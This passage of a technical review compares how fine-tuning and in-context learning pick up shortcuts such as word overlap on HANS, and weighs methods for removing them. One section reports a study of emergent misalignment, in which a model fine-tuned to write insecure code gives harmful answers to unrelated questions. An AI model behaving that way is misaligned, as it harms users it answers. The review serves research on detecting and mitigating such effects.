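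*DecodingTrust* (2023) describes a more direct test, with prompt examples chosen to suggest a false rule. In some prompts, every example of a given HANS pattern was an entailment, and in others every one was a non-entailment. Patterns involving passives and particular verbs misled both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though GPT-3.5 was misled more easily. With one set of verb examples, GPT-4's predictions became completely one-sided. A pattern based on relative clauses had little effect on either model. So, depending on the pattern, a model can pick up a shortcut from its prompt without any change to its weights.

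The choice of prompt examples also matters in training. *Contrast Matters* (2026) studies models fine-tuned on inputs that include solved examples, for tasks such as translation and writing database queries. Across four open models, training with random examples produced models that later gained little from relevant ones. Training with examples very similar to the input made models more likely to copy answers from the prompt and less accurate on inputs without a close match. Mixing the two kinds avoided both problems.

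### Reversed facts and syllogisms

More recent comparisons test how the two methods generalise from the same information. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on made-up facts that couldn't have been in its pre-training data. They either fine-tuned the model on a dataset or put the dataset in its prompt. For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only a sample.

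One dataset has 3,600 descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always comes before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". In the test, the model is given the description and has to choose among four names. It was almost always right when the dataset was in its prompt, but its accuracy was close to zero after fine-tuning.

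Guessing would give 25% accuracy, so the fine-tuned model was following a rule that led to the wrong answer, much as BERT did on the difficult half of HANS. Whatever the description, it always preferred names it had seen at the end of sentences in training. The training data included other celebrities whose descriptions came before their names, so the rule "end with one of these names" fitted the examples, and the model learned this rule instead of the more general relation.

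The advantage of in-context learning was smaller in other tests. It was still clear on 100 made-up comparisons, where the model learns that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and has to work out that glon are less dangerous than femp. It was much larger on simple syllogisms than on these comparisons. In a richer dataset of 110 invented categories, fine-tuning did better than chance even on reversals, probably because related facts gave the model other ways to find the answer. When the training data gave only a new category's parent category, in-context learning helped very little.

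A model with the facts in its prompt can look them up while answering, whereas a fine-tuned model has to recall them, so the two face different tasks even when given the same data. Lampinen and colleagues had the model read the training data in its prompt and write out what follows from it, such as reversed statements. When they added these inferences to the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model in many cases did better than in-context learning. Its earlier failures were therefore largely due to the training text leaving these inferences implicit.

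These results come from one model and mostly from nonsense words, which may make in-context reasoning harder. They also concern learning facts, while HANS concerns learning how to classify sentence pairs. A model might be better at reversing a fact given in its prompt than one learned through fine-tuning, but no better at ignoring word overlap when the examples are in its prompt.

### Learning an invented grammar

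In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion using strings of symbols generated by invented grammars. They gave 18 open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, between 1 and 1,024 valid strings. Then they tested whether each model assigned higher probabilities to new valid strings than to strings with one error. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random valid string above a random invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5.

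Every model exceeded 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. In-context learning varied much more between models. With up to 32 examples, seven models scored at least 0.75 and two scored below 0.6, and the larger model in a family wasn't always better. When the researchers changed between one and five rules of the grammar, the two methods performed about equally, and both did well only on the grammar closest to the original.

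Poor performance on a changed grammar is a different kind of failure from a poor HANS score. The training strings contain no evidence that a model should accept strings that follow different rules. In HANS, the task stays the same and only the usefulness of the shortcut changes.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested both methods on MNLI, where fine-tuning did better on the kinds of text used in training and on other kinds. They criticise Mosbach and colleagues for using measures that aren't comparable between the two methods. The concern is reasonable for raw probabilities of whole strings, but it hardly applies to the HANS results, which depend only on whether "Yes" or "No" is more probable. The MNLI test by Ghosh and colleagues likewise compares the right label with a wrong one.

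*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why fine-tuning can win even when all the examples fit in the prompt. Let Γ be the information about the answer that a model gains from the examples. Then, if the model retains the whole prompt,

$$\Gamma_{\text{fine-tuning}} - \Gamma_{\text{in-context}} \le \text{dec}$$

where dec is the information in the prompt that the model fails to use. A large lead for fine-tuning therefore means that the model is bad at learning from its prompt. This fits OPT, whose smaller versions got nothing useful from 16 examples, and it suggests that fine-tuning's lead should shrink as models get better at in-context learning. But the theory assumes that the test question comes from the same source as the examples, so it covers ordinary tests and not challenge sets such as HANS.

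### Word overlap in newer models

Larger models do better on HANS without fine-tuning, but not always by much. In the 2025 test by Min and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 82%, only slightly above what RoBERTa-large had reached after training on all of MNLI. GPT-4o needed no labelled examples, which is a big practical advantage, but its score doesn't show how fine-tuning on a few examples would affect the model.

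Word overlap may still affect newer models on other data. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reasoning step by step, on several inference datasets containing metaphors. The model generally did better on datasets where the premise and hypothesis were more alike. The paper suggests that high overlap may explain the model's good results on metaphors.

This is weak evidence of a shortcut. The measure was Levenshtein distance, the number of single edits needed to turn one text into the other, which tends to be higher for longer sentences. Accuracy was also lower on longer sentences, which may simply be harder. A better test would compare pairs of similar length and overlap with different labels, as HANS does.

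## Removing or preventing a learned shortcut

Adding counter-examples can weaken a shortcut, but someone has to write them. Tu and colleagues instead trained models on related tasks at the same time, which helped the models learn more from the few counter-examples already in a dataset. This improved accuracy on the difficult examples without lowering accuracy on ordinary ones.

Other repairs need no extra counter-examples. Some limit how much fine-tuning can change the weights, or reverse part of that change afterwards. Others change the inputs or state the right rule in words. Each repair also helps show what fine-tuning changed. For example, if a model does well again after a small edit to its input, it must still have had the knowledge it seemed to lack.

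### Keeping the weights near their starting values

Utama and colleagues treated the word-overlap shortcut as a case of catastrophic forgetting. An existing remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. Finding those weights takes samples of the old training data, so they used a simpler version that penalises all changes alike:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{FT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

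*L*_FT is the usual loss on the training examples, *θᵢ* is a weight's current value, *θᵢ*\* is its pre-trained value, and *λ* is 5,000. Because of the square, moving one weight by 0.01 costs as much as moving a hundred weights by 0.001. The balance between the two terms shifts during training:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.01\,(t-0.6T)}}$$

Here *t* is the current update and *T* is the total number of updates. In a run of 1,000 updates, α rises from 0.002 at the start to 0.5 at update 600 and 0.98 at the end, so the dominant term shifts from the penalty to the examples. In a run of 100 updates, α rises only from 0.35 to 0.60, so the balance between the two changes much less.

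They compared the penalty with layer freezing, which leaves the first layers at their pre-trained values and trains only the rest. These are the median scores for RoBERTa-large, which has 24 layers, with 512 examples per label:

| Training | MNLI | HANS | QQP (F1) | PAWS (F1) | SNLI | Scramble Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
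| With the penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| First 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |
| First 12 layers frozen | 83.5 | 54.3 | 81.9 | 35.3 | 87.1 | 50.5 |
| First 6 layers frozen | 84.2 | 52.9 | 82.1 | 32.7 | 87.9 | 50.1 |

The penalty raised the three challenge scores by 5.3 to 7.5 points and lowered the ordinary test scores by 0.5 to 1.6 points. It reversed about two thirds of the drop that fine-tuning had caused on HANS, but only about a third of the drops on PAWS and the Scramble Test.

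Freezing 18 layers gave a slightly better HANS score than the penalty, but it lowered the MNLI score by 7.8 points and worsened the Scramble Test score. Freezing 6 or 12 layers lowered the MNLI score only a little but didn't help on HANS. For this model, the penalty, which allows small changes in every layer, was a better compromise than freezing, which allows large changes in a few layers.

This was a few-shot test, with 16 to 512 examples per label. On HANS, the benefit was greatest at intermediate training set sizes, such as 32 examples per label, and on the lexical overlap pairs.

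The same penalty did much better against a planted shortcut. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) filtered Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on these reviews and tested it on unfiltered reviews that contained at least one of the words. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 53.3%, fine-tuning with the penalty scored 91.3%, and a model trained on unfiltered reviews scored 95.6%. They started from a sample of 50,000 reviews, so this wasn't a few-shot test.

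Chew and colleagues also looked at which words had internal vectors most similar to that of "movie". Before fine-tuning, these included "film" and "music". Afterwards, they included "flawed" and "disappointing", so the model was representing "movie" much like a negative word. The penalty largely prevented this.

The penalty probably helped more here because the pre-trained network already represented sentiment well. Training only a classifier head on the frozen network reached 77.3%, so the model could learn the task without the large changes that the penalty blocked. On HANS, keeping the model close to its starting point preserves much less, because the original model scored only 12.6 points above guessing.

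### Dropping part of the weight change

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, left training alone and edited the result. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and split the difference into components by singular value decomposition (SVD):

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each component responds to one direction in the input, *vᵢ*, and adds to the output in one direction, *uᵢ*. The singular value *σᵢ* gives its strength. Here is a small example with singular values of 4 and 2:

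$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Truncation keeps the first matrix on the right and drops the second. For the input (1, 1), fine-tuning changed the output by (4, 4), and truncation preserves that change. For the input (1, −1), fine-tuning changed the output by (2, −2). Truncation removes this change, so the layer again treats that input, and any multiple of it, as it did before fine-tuning.

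They fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on MNLI, QQP, CivilComments (whether an online comment is toxic) and FEVER (whether evidence supports a claim). In CivilComments the shortcut is the mention of an identity group, and in the other three it is word overlap. To measure reliance on the shortcut, they took the gap between accuracy on examples that fit it and accuracy on examples that don't. The table shows how much truncation reduced this gap at a cost of less than two points of accuracy, with the share of components kept in brackets:

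| Dataset | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 68% (20%) | 42% (20%) | 60% (5%) |
| FEVER | 42% (20%) | 34% (15%) | 44% (10%) |
| MNLI | 41% (5%) | 23% (10%) | 45% (5%) |
| QQP | 45% (5%) | 45% (5%) | 38% (5%) |

The gap shrank in all twelve cases. The abstract mentions a reduction of up to fivefold, but the largest in the table is 68%, or about threefold.

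Sun and Troitskii describe the method as label-free, but only the truncation itself is. The best share to keep ranged from 5% to 20%, and they found it by measuring accuracy and the gap at each setting, which requires labelled examples and knowledge of the shortcut. Choosing the best setting for each case also makes the reductions look somewhat larger than a user should expect. They trained on the full datasets, so it's unknown whether truncation works after few-shot fine-tuning.

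Three controls show that the choice of components matters. On CivilComments, keeping the smallest components instead of the largest destroyed accuracy faster than it closed the gap. Keeping a random selection gave results between those two. LoRA, which restricts the change to a small number of components from the start of training, didn't close the gap while keeping full accuracy.

Another experiment added a fixed marker to every negative film review in the training data, making the marker a perfect cue for the label. On a test set where the marker was equally common in both kinds of review, the original model scored about 88%, with almost no gap between reviews where the marker agreed with the label and reviews where it didn't. The fine-tuned model scored 51%, with about 93% accuracy where the marker agreed and about 10% where it didn't, a gap of 83 points.

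On this dataset, truncation helped only by undoing the fine-tuning. Removing more components raised accuracy and narrowed the gap until the model was nearly back to its original state, with 87% accuracy and a gap of 4 points. On the other datasets, truncation narrowed the gap while accuracy stayed about the same.

### Do these methods mainly undo the fine-tuning?

Both the penalty and truncation leave the weights closer to where they started. Truncation undoes more of the change than the word "tail" suggests. In the layers that Sun and Troitskii examined, the largest 73–78% of the components accounted for 90% of the sum of the squared singular values, so dropping the smallest 80–95% must remove at least about 30% of that sum.

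With the penalty, every score lies between those of the original model and the ordinarily fine-tuned one, which is consistent with a partial return to the original model. Sun and Troitskii say they can't tell how much of each reduction comes from selectively removing the shortcut and how much from moving back towards the original model.

Some ways of partly returning to the original model preserve task accuracy much better than others, so a partial return alone doesn't fully explain the results. Keeping the largest components worked better than keeping random ones, and the penalty reduced accuracy less than freezing 18 layers did. But this doesn't prove that the shortcut occupies its own part of the weight change. The original model may just be less biased, and a good method may keep the changes that matter most for accuracy while undoing the rest.

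A useful control would be to shrink the whole change by a constant factor until the model is as close to its starting point as the truncated one. In the small example, halving the change gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

which weakens the response to both kinds of input equally. If truncation closed more of the gap than shrinking did, at the same distance and accuracy, that would be evidence of selective removal. Neither paper makes this comparison.

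The answer matters in practice because returning to the original model's behavior can only restore what that model could do. The base model already scored 88% on film reviews, but the original RoBERTa-large scored only 62.6% on HANS.

### A shortcut in the largest component

Another method removes the opposite end of the weight change. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The paper treats the malicious attitude behind the training examples as a shortcut that the model learns along with the task.

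Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model with LoRA and finds the largest component, with directions *u* and *v*, of the change to each matrix. It then starts again from the original model and removes that component from every gradient *g*:

$$g \leftarrow g - (u^\top g\, v)\, u v^\top$$

If *g* were the matrix in the small example, this would delete the 2s and leave the part that truncation throws away.

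In a coding model with 32 billion parameters, GRASP reduced the share of misaligned answers from 59.1% to zero, or from 4.0% to zero if incoherent answers don't count. The model still wrote insecure code, its intended task, 92.3% of the time, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The effect was weaker in a small model fine-tuned on mostly right-leaning financial advice from Reddit. Its probability of giving a right-leaning answer on other political topics was 0.336 before fine-tuning, 0.473 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.397 with GRASP.

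The shortcut was in the largest component in one study and among the smaller ones in another. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the largest component approximates the shortcut if the shortcut changes the weights in the same direction in every example, changes them more than the task does, and the task is varied enough to spread over many components. An attitude shared by all the examples could meet these conditions. Word overlap in MNLI is less consistent, so it may end up in smaller components.

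This may also explain why truncation failed on the planted marker, which was on every negative review and so could have produced a large component. Sun and Troitskii say it failed because the marker was the only thing fine-tuning could learn. That can't be strictly true, because the reviews still expressed opinions. The two studies also aren't exactly comparable, since one trained all the weights and the other used LoRA.

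Someone who doesn't know the shortcut therefore can't assume it is at either end. GRASP may also be less reliable with few examples, because one source of error in finding the component shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. That error would be about 12 times as large with 48 examples as with the 7,049 conversations in one of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' datasets. All their tests used large training sets.

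### Averaging over edited inputs

A repair can also leave the weights alone. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, edit each test input to produce one version for every value of a known shortcut, then average the model's predictions:

$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s\, M(x_s)$$

*M*(*xₛ*) is the model's probability for a label when the input has shortcut value *s*, and the weights *wₛ* add up to 1. In one task, a model judges whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and the shortcut is a final sentence in which the user says the solution is correct, incorrect, or that they are unsure. The method runs the model once with each sentence and takes the weighted average of the probabilities, so the opinion the user actually gave no longer affects the result.

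The best weight for a value is the probability that a training example with this content would have had that value. With these weights, the average equals the probability of the label given the content alone. But the weights depend on the training data, and a user generally can't work them out from the trained model and unlabelled test inputs.

To see why, suppose there are only two opinions. For one solution, the model gives a 90% probability of "correct" after a favourable opinion and 10% after an unfavourable one. Two different training sets could produce these outputs:

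| Training set | Correct solutions with a favourable opinion | Incorrect solutions with a favourable opinion | Best weights | Right average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% |
| B | 97% | 31% | 0.8 and 0.2 | 74% |

The model's answers are the same in both cases, so they don't show which average is right. The test inputs don't show this either, because the link between opinions and labels may have changed since training.

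Giving each version equal weight is a simple alternative. In Matton and colleagues' theory, a given shortcut value shifts the log-odds of a label by the same amount for every input, so any fixed weights produce the best possible ranking of inputs, although the probabilities may be too high or too low. The versions can also be weighted by the probability the model assigns to their text. These weights are best if the model has learned the distribution of its training texts and the edits change only the shortcut.

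They fine-tuned six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on data with a strong shortcut, then reversed the shortcut in the test data. The second task was to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the shortcut. The scores below are the chance that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. "All text" models were trained to predict both the input and the label, while "label only" models were trained to predict only the label.

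| Method | Maths, all text | Maths, label only | Occupation, all text | Occupation, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.062 | 0.077 | 0.271 | 0.378 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.676 | 0.913 | 0.945 |
| Weights from text probability | 0.745 | 0.654 | 0.930 | 0.814 |
| Training on balanced data, no edits | 0.688 | 0.791 | 0.938 | 0.945 |

As the theory predicts, weights based on text probability worked best when the models had also learned to predict the input. Matton and colleagues use unlabelled test data to check whether these weights look reliable, and use equal weights if they don't.

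The fine-tuned models had therefore learned much more about the task than their unedited answers suggested, but the shortcut outweighed this knowledge. On maths, they ranked nearly all the solutions the wrong way round, yet the same weights scored 0.700 once the opinions cancelled out. With label-only training on maths, though, the score stayed well below that of models trained on balanced data, so the shortcut may also have kept the models from learning part of the task.

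A model can rank solutions well and still misjudge many of them. With equal weights and all-text training, the models were right on only 51.9% of the maths solutions at the usual cut-off of 50%. The method also removes information that may be useful. When the link between opinion and label stayed as it was in training, editing lowered the ranking score on maths from 0.961 to 0.700.

Matton and colleagues trained on 3,500 maths solutions and 2,000 biographies, so they didn't test few-shot fine-tuning. They also tested the models without fine-tuning, where equal weights raised the maths score from 0.113 to 0.609. Word overlap would be harder to edit than an opinion at the end of a text, because the editor would have to reduce the overlap without changing whether the premise entails the hypothesis. For example, it could change "The scientist resigned" to "The researcher quit".

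### Putting the rule into words

If the examples fit two rules, a developer could simply tell the model which one is right. Gao, Zhang and colleagues turned such statements into part of the loss. They made three versions of each training example: the original, one that begins with the right rule, and one that begins with a wrong rule. All three keep the correct answer, and the loss is

$$L = L_0 + \lambda\,(L_{\text{right}} - \gamma L_{\text{wrong}})$$

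with γ = 0.1 and λ between 0.3 and 1. Because of the minus sign, training makes the correct answer less probable after the wrong rule. Suppose λ is 1 and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 in the first two versions and 0.8 in the third. The loss is 0.19, and it falls to 0.05 if the 0.8 drops to 0.2. The test inputs contain neither rule.

Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned with the new loss on 200 arithmetic examples that fit two rules equally well. It followed the first rule on 96.3% of the test pairs when the developers chose that rule, and the second on 100% when they chose the other. After ordinary fine-tuning, the figures were 65.3% and 34.7%. Putting the right rule before each training example alone gave 54.2% and 51.6%.

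For NLI, the right rule told the model to use the full meaning of both sentences and not to predict entailment just because they share words. The wrong rule told it to rely on shared words. They trained on 1,000 MNLI pairs, or about 333 per label, with "neutral" and "contradiction" merged into one label:

| Model | Training | MNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ordinary | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
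| Llama 3.1 8B | right rule in the input | 91.7% | 98.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | new loss | 91.5% | 98.7% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ordinary | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | right rule in the input | 92.8% | 99.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | new loss | 92.9% | 99.0% | 50.3% |

The improvement is real progress for so little data, but both models still called about half of the non-entailment pairs entailments. The table also omits the spread across random seeds, and changing the seed can change HANS scores by more than these gains. The results after ordinary fine-tuning show that models of this size still rely heavily on word overlap after training on 1,000 examples.

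With 200 training cases, the new loss raised accuracy from 37.0% to 45.2% on invented patients with a misleading early diagnosis. In detecting toxic comments, with 646 training examples, it reached an F1 score (averaged over both labels) of about 0.71, while ordinary fine-tuning scored below 0.50. The wording of the rules mattered somewhat. In a test with more data, a general ten-word rule scored 0.852 and two longer rules about special cases scored 0.827 and 0.820, all higher than ordinary fine-tuning at 0.761.

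It isn't obvious why subtracting the third loss helps. In the arithmetic examples, the wrong rule also gives the correct answer, so training discourages the answer that following the wrong rule would produce. This can't teach the model what the wrong rule means. Still, adding the loss instead of subtracting it lowered the arithmetic results to 60.0% and 84.2%. Gao, Zhang and colleagues say their analysis of the gradients doesn't fully explain the benefit.

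### Explaining each example

Explaining every example separately has worked less well. Zhou and Tan (2021), in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, wrote explanations for 118 HANS templates. For a sentence about chaplains near a singer, for instance, the explanation is that the chaplains near the singer are still the chaplains. One BERT model learned to write such explanations, and another predicted the label from the sentence pair and the generated explanation.

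This was a few-shot test, with 1 to 16 examples from each training template, or roughly 90 to 1,500 in total. The examples come from HANS and, unlike an MNLI sample, include many counter-examples. The model with explanations always did worse than one trained on labels alone, on both familiar and unfamiliar words and templates.

The generated explanations scored well on BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. But when the test sentences used new words, 99% of the explanations mentioned people or places that weren't in the sentences. Training BERT on explanations for SNLI first reduced this to about 60%.

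Accuracy rose sharply when Zhou and Tan supplied the correct explanations at test time. This is weak evidence that explanations help a model reason, because the phrase "we do not know" appeared only in explanations of non-entailment and the classifier could use it as a shortcut.

Using a stronger model to write the explanations may not be enough. Gao, Zhang and colleagues had a large language model write reasoning for their toxic-comment examples, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce both the reasoning and the label. Llama scored 0.700 when the larger model was not given the correct labels and 0.690 when it was, compared with 0.761 for ordinary fine-tuning. On a harder version of the arithmetic task, accuracy was 0% after training on written reasoning, 10.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 61.6% after training using the loss with the two rules.
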